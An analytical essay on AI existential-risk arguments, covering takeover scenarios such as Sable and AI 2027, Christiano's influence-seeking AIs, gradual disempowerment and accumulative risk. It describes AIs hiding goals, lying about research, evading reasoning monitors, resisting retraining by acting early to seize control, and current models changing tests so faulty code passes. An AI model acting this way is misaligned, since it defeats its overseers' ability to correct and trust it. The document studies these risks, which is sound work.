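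In a reply to Harms, Collier withdrew her claim that the book's argument depends on a classic intelligence explosion. She still thought it depended on a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first dangerous AI and earlier systems. She said she was mainly objecting to the book's certainty, and would have agreed that building a superintelligence carries an unacceptably high risk. Harms agreed that the book doesn't prove that everyone will certainly die. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about what a book with that title has to prove.

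### Does Sable make a jump?

Collier argued that the story itself contains the discontinuity. She wrote that Sable "quite literally wakes up overnight", with a new ability and a new desire to escape. No earlier AI in the story could deliberately change itself during training, and none had developed a way of thinking that its makers couldn't read.

One reader replied that a new generation of AI often brings several advances at once. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, OpenAI's models learned to use outside tools, to reason at length before answering, and to learn from text written by other AIs. The reader thought Sable's night was a somewhat extreme case of ordinary progress and pointed out that earlier models in the book had already thought about avoiding retraining.

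Scott Alexander, a blogger who worked on *AI 2027*, sided with Collier on this point. Most researchers who worry about AI expect many systems to improve gradually over several years. He felt that Sable's new technique was there to replace this picture with one where a single AI goes from safe to dangerous in a moment. Rob Bensinger, who also works at MIRI, answered that the sixteen-hour run was based on the recent performance of OpenAI's o3, which did much better than earlier models on ARC-AGI, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles.

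That precedent supports the story only in part, because a leap on one test needn't mean a leap in general ability. When reasoning models arrived, the top score on Epoch's combined index was less than two months ahead of its recent trend. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, objected that a company with a new technique of this kind would probably try it on a few chips before using more, and so would see the change coming. He added that a careless company might well lose control anyway.

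Another reader suggested how the monitoring could fail without any jump in ability. Suppose that a program that can't recognise sarcasm checks an AI's reasoning, and the AI starts using it. The AI is no more capable than before, but the program now misinterprets its reasoning. Similarly, an update that changed how an AI expressed its thoughts could suddenly make a monitoring system useless while every benchmark stayed on its trend. The story therefore needs a sudden failure of oversight, which could happen with or without a leap in intelligence to cause it.

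### One chance to get it right

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, a page on the book's website, explains the argument in terms of two periods. People have to align an AI, meaning give it goals compatible with their own, before it is strong enough to kill them, and the alignment has to hold afterward. Nobody can thoroughly test an alignment method under the later conditions, because a failed test could be fatal.

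This dividing line exists even if progress is perfectly smooth. If the chance of an AI succeeding at a takeover rises steadily from zero to 100 per cent over ten years, some AI will still be the first that would succeed if it tried. Bensinger's example is a general who receives only one new soldier a day. The army never jumps in size, but one day it is big enough for a coup, and his loyalty when he had ten soldiers doesn't show what he will do with ten thousand.

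Kraus objects that the book doesn't make clear why there would be such a clean break between AIs that are safe to study and AIs that are not. The example of the general partly answers this, because the consequences of a failure change even though the AI may hardly change from one month to the next. Still, people can learn a lot about a general over the years, and most countries have an army that could overthrow the government but doesn't. These countries have had a long time to develop the laws and habits that keep the army loyal, and Collier expects gradual progress in AI to help in the same way.

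Smooth progress also produces AIs with a small but real chance of taking over. If one of them tried and failed, people would learn from the attempt. A patient AI would wait for better odds, but waiting is risky if its makers may replace or retrain it. Suppose an AI has a 10 per cent chance of success today and would have a 50 per cent chance in a year. Waiting improves its prospects only if it has more than a 20 per cent chance of lasting the year with its goals intact. Companies often replace their models within months, so some misaligned AIs might have a reason to act before they are likely to succeed. Sable also has to hurry, because Galvanic runs it at full power for only one night.

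Harms suggests why there may be no such attempts. Planning a takeover is useless to an AI too weak to carry it out, so training may not encourage such plans until an AI is strong enough. The first AI that schemes seriously could then also be the first that can succeed. He considers this an open question and says his argument doesn't depend on it.

Collier replies that no fixed level of intelligence is enough to take over the world, because success depends on the world as well as the AI. Harms defines what nobody should build as a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over, and Collier points out that such an AI can take over by definition. A real superintelligence might far exceed human experts and still fail, perhaps because its biological weapons needed years of experiments. Collier expects a wide range of abilities between expert level and the power to take over, and thinks that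 what happens in that range depends on how people and other AIs respond. If defences improve along with AI, the level of ability needed to take over rises.

A simple calculation shows how much the one-chance argument can support. Suppose that a safety method has worked on every AI so far, and call the chance that this record is a good guide to the first dangerous AI q. If it is a good guide, say the risk of failure is 10 per cent. If it isn't, say the risk is 99 per cent. Then:

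risk of failure = q × 10% + (1 − q) × 99%

| Chance that the record is a good guide (q) | Risk of failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 19% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 4% | 95% |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what each side gets right. The risk is alarming even for someone who is fairly confident that earlier systems are informative about later ones, so the case for serious danger doesn't depend on a discontinuity. But to be 95 per cent sure of disaster, a person has to be almost sure that success with earlier systems shows nothing about later ones. A radical jump in ability would be a good reason to think so, and without such a jump the authors need another reason.

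One can also reach near-certainty of catastrophe without assuming a discontinuity. The calculation assumes that the safety method has worked so far. If methods keep failing on weaker AIs and companies build stronger ones anyway, that record of failure may be an excellent guide to what happens next. The argument then depends on how people behave rather than on how AI advances.

### Is present work irrelevant or just insufficient?

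The philosopher William MacAskill criticised the book for skipping the period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. In his view, people can align an AI somewhat below human level, use it to help align a slightly better one, and so on, so they don't have to align a superintelligence by themselves. He thinks Yudkowsky is wrong to treat a gradual rise in AI capability as having little or no value.

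Bensinger replied that critics had misunderstood the claim about present safety research, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider insufficient rather than irrelevant. He wrote that slower progress would help, but only in the way that alchemists would have had a better chance of turning lead into gold in ten years than in one. He also expects little from AI assistants, because he thinks those weak enough to trust will be stumped or confidently wrong, and those clever enough to solve the problem may have reasons to sabotage the work.

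He also doubted that progress would stay gradual. Christiano had once put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, and in 2022 he said he might raise this to 50 per cent if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics. Christiano lost the bet, but one result in one field is only a modest reason to change a forecast, and broader measurements since then show progress accelerating without a large jump.

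MacAskill answered that he takes the danger seriously and has put the existential risk from AI at 1 to 10 per cent. His best guess is that once AI does all AI research, three to five years of progress at the current rate will happen in one year. He gives a much larger speed-up a 10 to 20 per cent chance. But he asked how anyone can be so confident that no amount of work will be enough, even with help from AI and extra time, if present work is only insufficient.

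Bensinger's comparisons assume an answer to that question instead of supporting one. Alchemists failed because no chemical process can turn lead into gold, so that comparison assumes that alignment is out of reach. He also compares gradual takeoff to driving off a 200-foot cliff and sudden takeoff to driving off a 2,000-foot cliff, which assumes that both are fatal.

However, the acceleration MacAskill forecasts would be enough to strain his plan, even without a sudden jump. If a generation of AI represents six months of progress at today's rate, his best guess implies six to ten generations in a year. Researchers would have five to nine weeks to check each one before relying on it to align the next. AI assistants would speed up the checking, but some faults appear only after people have used a system for a while. If each step had a 95 per cent chance of working and nobody could correct a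 mistake, there would be only a 60 per cent chance that ten steps all worked.

The behavior of current AI systems gives some support to each side. In a discussion with Collier, readers mentioned that o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 sometimes cheated on programming tasks, for example by changing a test so their faulty code would pass. One reader said that the companies knew about the problem before release and couldn't solve it in time. Collier thought they could have solved it if they had made it a priority. If she is right, the failure came more from carelessness than from technical difficulty, but carelessness with a stronger AI would be as deadly as being unable to solve the problem.

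Shlegeris argues that the book defends a narrower thesis than the one in its title. He is sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if somebody built a superintelligence with today's methods in a world like today's. But by the time anyone builds one, people may have worked for years with AIs far more powerful than today's. The title's claim also depends on the premise that this experience won't make enough difference, and he says the book barely argues for it.

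A sudden leap would support that premise by leaving no time for the experience. Since Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't need a sudden leap, they have to argue that people would waste the time. Bensinger points to companies that break their promises and patch each fault just well enough to carry on. This is a serious argument, but it is a prediction about politics and business, where near-certainty is even harder to justify than in engineering.

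Kraus thinks the book portrays people as too passive. In the story, Galvanic does no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful rules, and spies who detect Sable's cyberattacks blame human hackers. The plague lasts for years without anyone suspecting an AI. That last assumption has become harder to believe since the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026.

### Would people stop at a checkpoint?

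Critics of the extinction argument often claim that gradual progress leaves many opportunities to intervene. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, put the claim into a formal argument, drawing on Richards and colleagues and on Schmidt's remark about turning off the computers:

1. Before a superintelligence can threaten humanity, events have to pass several checkpoints.
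2. The checkpoints include building it, giving up control of the resources it needs, fully automating the economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down once it becomes a threat.
3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
4. Therefore people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

The conclusion is only that people can prevent the catastrophe, and many of those who warn of extinction would agree. Yudkowsky and Soares also want people to stop at a checkpoint, the decision to build a superintelligence. The argument is reassuring only if people would also recognise the right moment and act.

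Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints would help once a superintelligence exists. They argue that it could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into military networks, and keep copies of itself in many places in case someone tried to turn it off. They infer these abilities largely from the definition of superintelligence. Collier's objection applies here too, because better planning doesn't guarantee success against determined opponents.

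They find the decision whether to build a superintelligence more promising, but see two problems. First, people may not recognise that they are about to build a dangerous system, since AIs have gained abilities that their makers didn't predict, and tools for examining an AI's internal workings can give plausible but false explanations. The evidence on unpredicted abilities is weaker than it once seemed, because all-or-nothing scoring produced many of the apparent leaps in ability. The second problem is getting competitors to stop together. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and no leading laboratory joined. Companies might respond differently after a disaster than they did to this warning about future danger.

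Swoboda and colleagues divide the checkpoints into those before and after superintelligence, which also leaves out the period that MacAskill and Collier care about most, when AIs outperform human experts but can't yet take over. Gradual progress would make this period longer and give people more time to act. But it could also make the right moment to act harder to recognise, because each new system would seem only slightly more dangerous than the last, which did no great harm. A government watching Bensinger's general would have the same trouble deciding when to stop sending soldiers, but it could limit the size of the army in advance. An AI company could likewise commit to stopping at a particular test result, provided the test measured the right ability and its competitors agreed to stop there too.

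## Catastrophes that need no discontinuity

Several researchers have described catastrophes in which AI improves steadily and people never find the right moment to stop. Some end in a takeover by AIs. In others, people slowly lose their influence, or society breaks down under many smaller harms, without a takeover.

### A whimper and a bang

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) is the best-known alternative to the Skynet story. Christiano thinks a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly dominates the world is "probably not what failure will look like", and he offers a two-part story instead.

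The first part depends on the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A campaign can learn by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice. Helping Bob work out whether he should vote for her is much harder, because there is no quick way to measure whether the help worked. Machine learning widens this gap by making trial and error far more powerful. For example, a police force might use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel safer, and the AI might do this best by hiding failures and intimidating people who complain.

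For a while, people fix such problems by choosing better measures. As the systems grow more complex, fixing the problems becomes too hard for people, so they hand that work to AI, which again pursues something measurable. Christiano expects no clear point at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people do get richer for a time. He calls this "going out with a whimper".

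The second part adds AIs that seek influence. Training tries out a huge number of behaviours and keeps those that score well. An AI that wanted influence for its own purposes would also score well, because pleasing its trainers is a good way to gain influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such AIs, but finds it very plausible that it would by default. He sees a reason for hope in the fact that training changes a system in small steps, so an AI might settle into roughly the right behaviour before it is clever enough to gain anything by scheming.

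Influence-seeking AIs would do useful work for as long as people could manage without them. But people would depend on them more each year, until society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. From then on, the AIs would gain more by seizing control than by cooperating. A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack might set off the first failures. These would put other systems into conditions their training did not cover, which would make them fail too.

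The danger is that the failures happen together. Suppose 1,000 automated systems each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given month. If they fail independently, about ten fail every month, and the chance that even 50 fail in the same month is negligible. If they are all copies of one model and fail under the same conditions, the average is still ten a month, but all 1,000 fail in one month out of 100 and none fail in the rest. A society could live with about ten independent failures a month indefinitely, but it might not survive 1,000 at once. Until that happened, the copies would look safer than the independent systems, because none of them would have failed.

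In Christiano's scenario, smooth growth leads to a sudden outcome because dependence on AI rises gradually while the ability to recover is lost at a threshold. The AIs need no secret agreement, since each can respond separately to the same change in its prospects. The end might even be bloodless. Generals could give an order, find that the automated army ignores it, and discover that every means of enforcing the order has the same fault.

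Catastrophe may not require superintelligence either. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe a future in which millions of human-level AIs control much of the economy and many weapons. The danger then comes from how many AIs there are and what they control, and no single AI has to be far more capable than people.

The story depends on other strong assumptions, though. Influence-seeking has to be common among AIs from different companies, and people have to put AIs in charge of the police, the army and the power supply without knowing whether they can trust them. Christiano expects smaller disasters first, such as an automated company that runs off with its customers' money. He also warns that if people deal well with small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one. He may be right, but this makes the story harder to test, because it fits both a run of accidents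 and a lack of them.

### Smooth growth in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is more specific. A fictional American company called OpenBrain automates programming in early 2027 and the rest of AI research soon after. Its AI develops goals of its own and lies about research that could expose them. The lie becomes public and causes an outcry, but a Chinese rival is only a few months behind.

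The scenario then has two endings. In one, the government brings in outside researchers, who switch to a kind of AI whose reasoning people can read, and a committee of officials and company leaders ends up controlling a safe superintelligence. In the other, OpenBrain carries on, and the government uses OpenBrain's AI throughout the armed forces and to build robots at great speed. Once there are enough robots to replace people, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon.

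The killing is abrupt, but the AI's position improves step by step beforehand, and people hand over most of its power willingly. The scenario also gives a number for the speed of OpenBrain's research at each stage. A multiplier of 4 means that the company makes as much progress in a week as it would make in four weeks without AI. The last two columns follow from the multiplier:

| Stage | Multiplier | Time for a year's progress at the old rate | How far a monthly release would beat the old trend |
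|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman programmer | 4 | 3 months | 3 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 15 days | 2 years |
| Superhuman at any remote job | 100 | 3.7 days | 8 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 1.5 days | 21 years |
| General superintelligence | 2,000 | 4.4 hours | 167 years |

A chart that OpenBrain's engineers updated every hour would show a smooth curve. But someone who saw only monthly releases would find, by AI Impacts' method, a ten-year discontinuity once the multiplier passed 121, and one of more than a hundred years by the end of the scenario. So *AI 2027* avoids a discontinuity only for people inside OpenBrain, and it assumes an extreme acceleration instead of a jump. Most of Davidson and Houlden's simulations produced a far smaller speed-up.

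The ending doesn't require progress that fast. It depends on an AI that hides its goals, a race that discourages caution, and enough robots to replace people. All three could arise over several years of much slower progress, though people would then have longer to notice what was happening.

### How the scenario has fared

According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), measurable progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the intelligence explosion begins about 21 months after publication and ends about 33 months after it. Dividing both figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the explosion would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expects growth in computing power and staff to slow, and its estimate after adjusting for this is mid-2028 to mid-2030.

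The figure of 65 per cent depends on how much weight each prediction gets. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally raises the average pace to 75 per cent, but the group gave less weight to computing power because it considers other measures more informative. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than predicted. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, was 74.5 per cent in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85.

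The most important measurement for the explosion is how much AI speeds up AI research, and the group had overestimated the starting value of this speedup. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was close to what it had originally assumed for the beginning of the scenario. All the graded predictions concern the period before the explosion, so even a perfect score would have shown only that the group could forecast ordinary progress, not that AI research can become 250 times as fast.

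The group's forecasts have since moved closer again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, moved his median date for an automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028. He means an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using it. The group shortened its forecasts slightly more in its next update.

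Kokotajlo and his co-authors presented *AI 2027* as only "one of many possible futures", so a wrong date or detail doesn't refute the general picture, and a correct one does little to confirm it.

### Can a small lead be decisive?

OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind it in the scenario. The AI Futures Project found that the real gap between the top American companies was between zero and two months. It therefore wrote a second scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two competitors are one month behind the leader.

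Even a short lead could bring a decisive strategic advantage, according to an argument from military history. Since the Industrial Revolution, technology has moved fast enough that a great power could several times have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about ten years, and the German forces of 1939 would probably have beaten all the armies of 1910 combined. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as it was during the Industrial Revolution, a lead of between about four months and three years would be equivalent to one of 30 years, and technology companies sometimes get that far ahead.

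The forecaster who made this argument in 2019 later found a serious mistake in it. He had assumed that the lead would stay the same length while everything else sped up. Suppose the leader is three years ahead when the field makes 100 discoveries a year, so it has 300 that its rivals lack. If the field speeds up tenfold, the rivals can make 300 discoveries in less than four months. The lead needed for conquest has fallen from 30 years to three, but the leader's actual lead has fallen from three years to 0.3, so it is no closer to dominating its rivals.

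The acceleration helps the leader only if its own secret discoveries speed up too, so that its lead in time holds while its lead in ability grows. For example, if two companies stayed four months apart during an intelligence explosion, the gap in their abilities would widen. If most research is public, both companies can use it, and the gap in time shrinks. The argument therefore requires one company to make a large share of the world's progress by itself. The argument's author later guessed that 30 per cent might be enough.

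Keeping discoveries secret is also expensive. A company needs chips, electricity and other firms' inventions, and it has to sell something to pay for them. It could sell the use of its AI without revealing the methods, as Google does with its search engine, or a government could fund everything through taxes. But even if a two-month lead never shrank, progress would have to become 180 times as fast for that lead to equal 30 years of progress at the earlier pace, and the argument doesn't assume a speedup that large.

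But a lead might matter even without a war. A company, or an AI that controlled one, could try to take over its own government through lobbying, persuasion and some crime. It would need an advantage over officials and voters rather than over every army in the world. This scenario is much closer to Christiano's, in which AIs gain power through existing institutions.

### Disempowerment without a takeover

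In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a catastrophe in which no AI has to scheme or attack. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people, and that AI could remove that need.

The economy would change first. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and any company that refuses loses business to those that don't. Then they replace managers, so people lose their part in economic decisions as well as their wages. If the economy tripled in size while workers' share of income fell from 60 to 10 per cent, total wages would fall from 60 units to 30 for every 100 units of earlier output. A transfer of another 10 per cent of the new output would restore what workers had lost, so they needn't be poor. But they would depend on somebody's willingness to pay, whereas previously they could bargain by refusing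 to work.

In culture, AI makes more and more of what people read, watch and listen to, and becomes their companion and adviser. Until now, ideas have spread only through people, which has tended to limit the spread of ideas that ruin the people who hold them. AIs can create ideas and pass them to one another, and companies can adjust what AI produces until it exploits human weaknesses.

The state is the last defence, but governments also depend on people. They need workers to pay taxes, officials to carry out orders, and soldiers, who may refuse to shoot at their neighbours. A government that taxed AI companies and employed AI officials and police could do without them. Its citizens might still vote, but they would have little to threaten it with if it ignored the result. The companies could also use their wealth to influence laws, and the culture could persuade people to accept those laws.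 Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, describes the outcome as an effectively irreversible drift in which institutions slowly stop serving human interests.

The scenario doesn't depend on a jump, a concentrated lead or a sudden outcome. But it has at least as many conditions as the Skynet plot:

1. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly all work, including physical work.
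2. Companies and governments use it in place of people rather than alongside them.
3. Governments stop needing their citizens.
4. People fail to use their votes, property and numbers to prevent this while they still can.
5. Nobody can reverse it later.
6. The result is bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

If each condition has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that they all happen is 26 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is under 2 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, as they were for Skynet, but the same arithmetic applies to slow scenarios.

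The first condition needs no sudden jump, but it does need an enormous rise in ability, and robotics is still well behind software. History gives mixed support for the third condition. Some governments funded by oil pay little attention to their citizens, which is a reasonable comparison for a state funded by AI. Yet Norway grew rich from oil and remained a democracy, because it had strong institutions before it found oil. Retired people also do hardly any paid work but have great political influence in many countries. Pensioners do live in states that still need everyone else, and no country has tested what happens when a government needs nobody, but this leaves the third condition uncertain rather than likely.

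Whether the sixth condition holds depends partly on the definition of existential catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues include extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They don't include AI gaining political control while people remain free in their private lives. A broader definition would include that outcome if the loss of control were permanent and humanity could otherwise have had a much better future. Part of the apparent probability of gradual disempowerment therefore comes from including outcomes that are less terrible than extinction.

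### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. A decisive catastrophe is one abrupt, large event, such as an attack by a superintelligence. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who held that an existential catastrophe has to be "the decisive moment of human history". In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken society until it collapses after an event it could once have survived.

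Her example is set in 2040. False images and tailored propaganda have made it hard for people to agree on facts. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power networks, and small laboratories use AI to make deadlier germs. Governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1 per cent own more than 70 per cent of all wealth, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.

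Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash and people riot. They don't believe their governments, so nobody can organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh calls this scenario the "perfect storm" because problems that people could have handled one at a time arrive together.

In this scenario a gradual cause has a sudden outcome, and the trigger is large. A simultaneous blackout of three continents would be a disaster in any society, but the accumulation affects whether it lasts for weeks or leads to war.

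Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has recovered from earlier collapses of civilisation. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19's disruption of economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a crisis can spread quickly, but it isn't evidence that one can be permanent, because the world recovered. The same connections carried vaccines and medical data between countries. A collapse is an existential catastrophe only if it kills nearly everyone or permanently prevents recovery, and riots and market crashes usually do neither. The engineered germs and wars in her scenario might do one or the other. If so, most of the scenario's existential danger comes from a few extreme threats, and the accumulated harms raise the chance that somebody releases the germs or starts a war.

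Still, her distinction corrects a mistake. Researchers often treat misinformation, surveillance and unemployment as separate from existential risk, although these problems can weaken a society's ability to deal with a worse one. She wants separate bodies to monitor each field and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks that build up across many banks.

### Resistance and repair

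Jedlička objects that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh include feedback that makes things worse but not feedback that makes them better. He thinks they portray society as sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, when rapid technological change has usually provoked some.

A simple model shows how much depends on this:

yearly change in damage = new damage − (repair rate × existing damage)

Suppose that AI adds one unit of damage a year and that society collapses at 15 units. If people repair 10 per cent of the damage every year, the total levels off at 10 units and society never collapses. If they repair only 5 per cent, the total heads towards 20 and passes 15 after about 27 years. A modest difference in the repair rate can therefore determine whether society collapses. Kasirzadeh in effect hypothesises that this rate falls as the damage grows, because weakened institutions are worse at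 repairing anything. Jedlička, by contrast, expects people to react more strongly as the damage becomes obvious.

Jedlička overstates his case a little. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries on the way to collapse and mentions citizens who resist surveillance. Jedlička himself notes that Kulveit and colleagues consider a revolution and assume that AI-equipped security forces would prevent it. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano expects popular movements for reform and says that some states may slow down sharply. So the gradual models include resistance, but it fails in all of them. Citizens' resistance leads to more surveillance, reformers don't know what to reform, and states that slow down fall behind their rivals.

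Jedlička's historical examples don't show that it would succeed. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. He grants that the direct effects were often short-lived, and both kinds of machine spread anyway. The 2023 strike in which Hollywood writers demanded rules on the use of AI is more encouraging. He suggests that skilled professionals may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were.

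But a strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI would take away this leverage just as people had most reason to use it. Resistance therefore has the best chance early on, when workers are still needed, but the harm is also small then and unlikely to bring people onto the streets. Jedlička replies that people act on what they expect as well as on what has already happened. Depositors who expect a healthy bank to fail, for example, can ruin it by withdrawing their money.

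He calls the corresponding event for AI a "social singularity", in which the expectation of superintelligence causes a political upheaval large enough to redirect the technology before superintelligence exists. People might ban AI research, or divide into a bloc that lives off AI and a movement that wants to destroy it. Predicting a technological singularity could then prevent it.

His objection reintroduces an abrupt break, but in society rather than technology. The rarity of technological jumps in history is no evidence against such a break, because revolutions are much more common than hundred-year leaps in technology and regularly surprise even their participants. But Jedlička doesn't claim that the upheaval would end well. A government might crush the movement and leave the existing order stronger, and he accepts that an AI takeover could happen regardless of what the public thinks.

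Even a successful movement might not be enough. Cappelen and colleagues point out that a ban on more powerful AI would have to last for thousands of years to keep people safe. Governments would have to agree that the danger was real, and each would be tempted to break the agreement while the others kept it. Controls on the scarce chips that AI needs would make cheating harder. Cappelen and colleagues also suggest using accidents to win support for a ban, which at least gives the angry public that Jedlička expects something definite to demand.

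### Does slow adoption leave room to adapt?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that society is heading for either kind of catastrophe. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing AI methods from building products with them, which is slower, and from organisations learning to use those products, which is slower still. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over a similar period. Meanwhile, more and more human work would be supervising AI, with the kinds of safeguards people already use for other dangerous machines, such as monitoring, audits and limits on what a system may do.

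Cotton-Barratt and Ord, then researchers at Oxford, had earlier seen similar advantages in a slow takeoff. They argued that it would give people time for safety work in which each step builds on the last, and that it would probably leave many competing AIs in existence, so the failure of any one would matter less. The second advantage disappears if the competing AIs share a fault, as they do in Christiano's story. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *how do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well but not clearly safer in every respect, because AI would transform the economy and society long before it was superhuman.

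Slow adoption in the wider economy doesn't stop an AI company from using its own products immediately. In *AI 2027*, most of the acceleration happens inside OpenBrain, which has no old factories to redesign. Hospitals and law firms could take 20 years to adapt without delaying the intelligence explosion. Slow adoption would, however, delay the robots and the automated army, which the AI in that scenario needs before it can do without people. So Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weak against a rapid gain in ability but considerably stronger against a rapid takeover.

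Evidence about the speed of adoption is mixed. The AI Futures Project reports that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year in September 2025, after its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. But personal assistants that order food or book travel struggled to find users. Sales also don't show whether buyers have handed over any important decision to the product.

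Competition is a more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. A factory owner who was slow to install electric motors lost some profit, but a country that is slow to automate its army may fear losing a war. In *AI 2027*, the AI uses the race with China as an excuse to be deployed ever more widely. Safety rules slow adoption only while governments are willing to accept the disadvantage.

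Slow adoption can still end in dependence. Electricity took decades to spread, and rich countries now can't function without it. Whether AI would gradually disempower people depends on whether human supervision remains effective as AI spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor think it could, because people can control machines that are better than they are at particular tasks. Christiano thinks supervision would become too complicated for people. Both may be right, but at different levels of AI ability.

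The two camps have since agreed on something close to this. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with several of the *AI 2027* team, says that AI will remain a normal technology until what it calls strong AGI arrives. It adds that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. The two camps still disagree about how soon that could happen. The historical record of slow adoption is therefore a good guide to the next few years, but its best-known defenders agree that it may not be a good guide to the systems in the catastrophe scenarios.

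### A leap or a long failure

The gradual models assume less about technology than Skynet or grey goo do. None requires a machine to jump decades ahead of its predecessors in one step, and most would work if AI kept improving as steadily as it has since 2024 for long enough. But they also require people to keep failing to stop the process for as long as it lasts.

Suppose people have a 10 per cent chance each year of recognising the danger and dealing with it for good. The chance that they fail to do so is 73 per cent over three years but 12 per cent over 20. If the yearly chance of success is 2 per cent, the chance of failure over 20 years is 67 per cent. Someone who thinks slow disempowerment is likely therefore has to believe that the yearly chance of a lasting correction is very low, or that it falls as AI spreads. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason it might fall, which is that people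 lose bargaining power as AI spreads. Either belief is still a strong assumption about politics, and the evidence for it is no better than the evidence for a large technological jump.

Loss of control in a broad sense is probably more likely to happen as the gradual models describe than as the films do, because the gradual models cover many more ways for things to go wrong. The comparison is much less clear for extinction, because a slow loss of influence has no obvious final step in which everybody dies. In the scenarios that include such a step, it is a takeover, a war or a plague.

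Christiano's second part and a slower version of *AI 2027* seem to rest on the most modest combination of assumptions. They take years rather than decades, so people have to fail for only a short time, and they need no single leap in ability. They do need misaligned AIs that can hide their intentions from the people who test them, and smooth progress doesn't make that any more or less likely.
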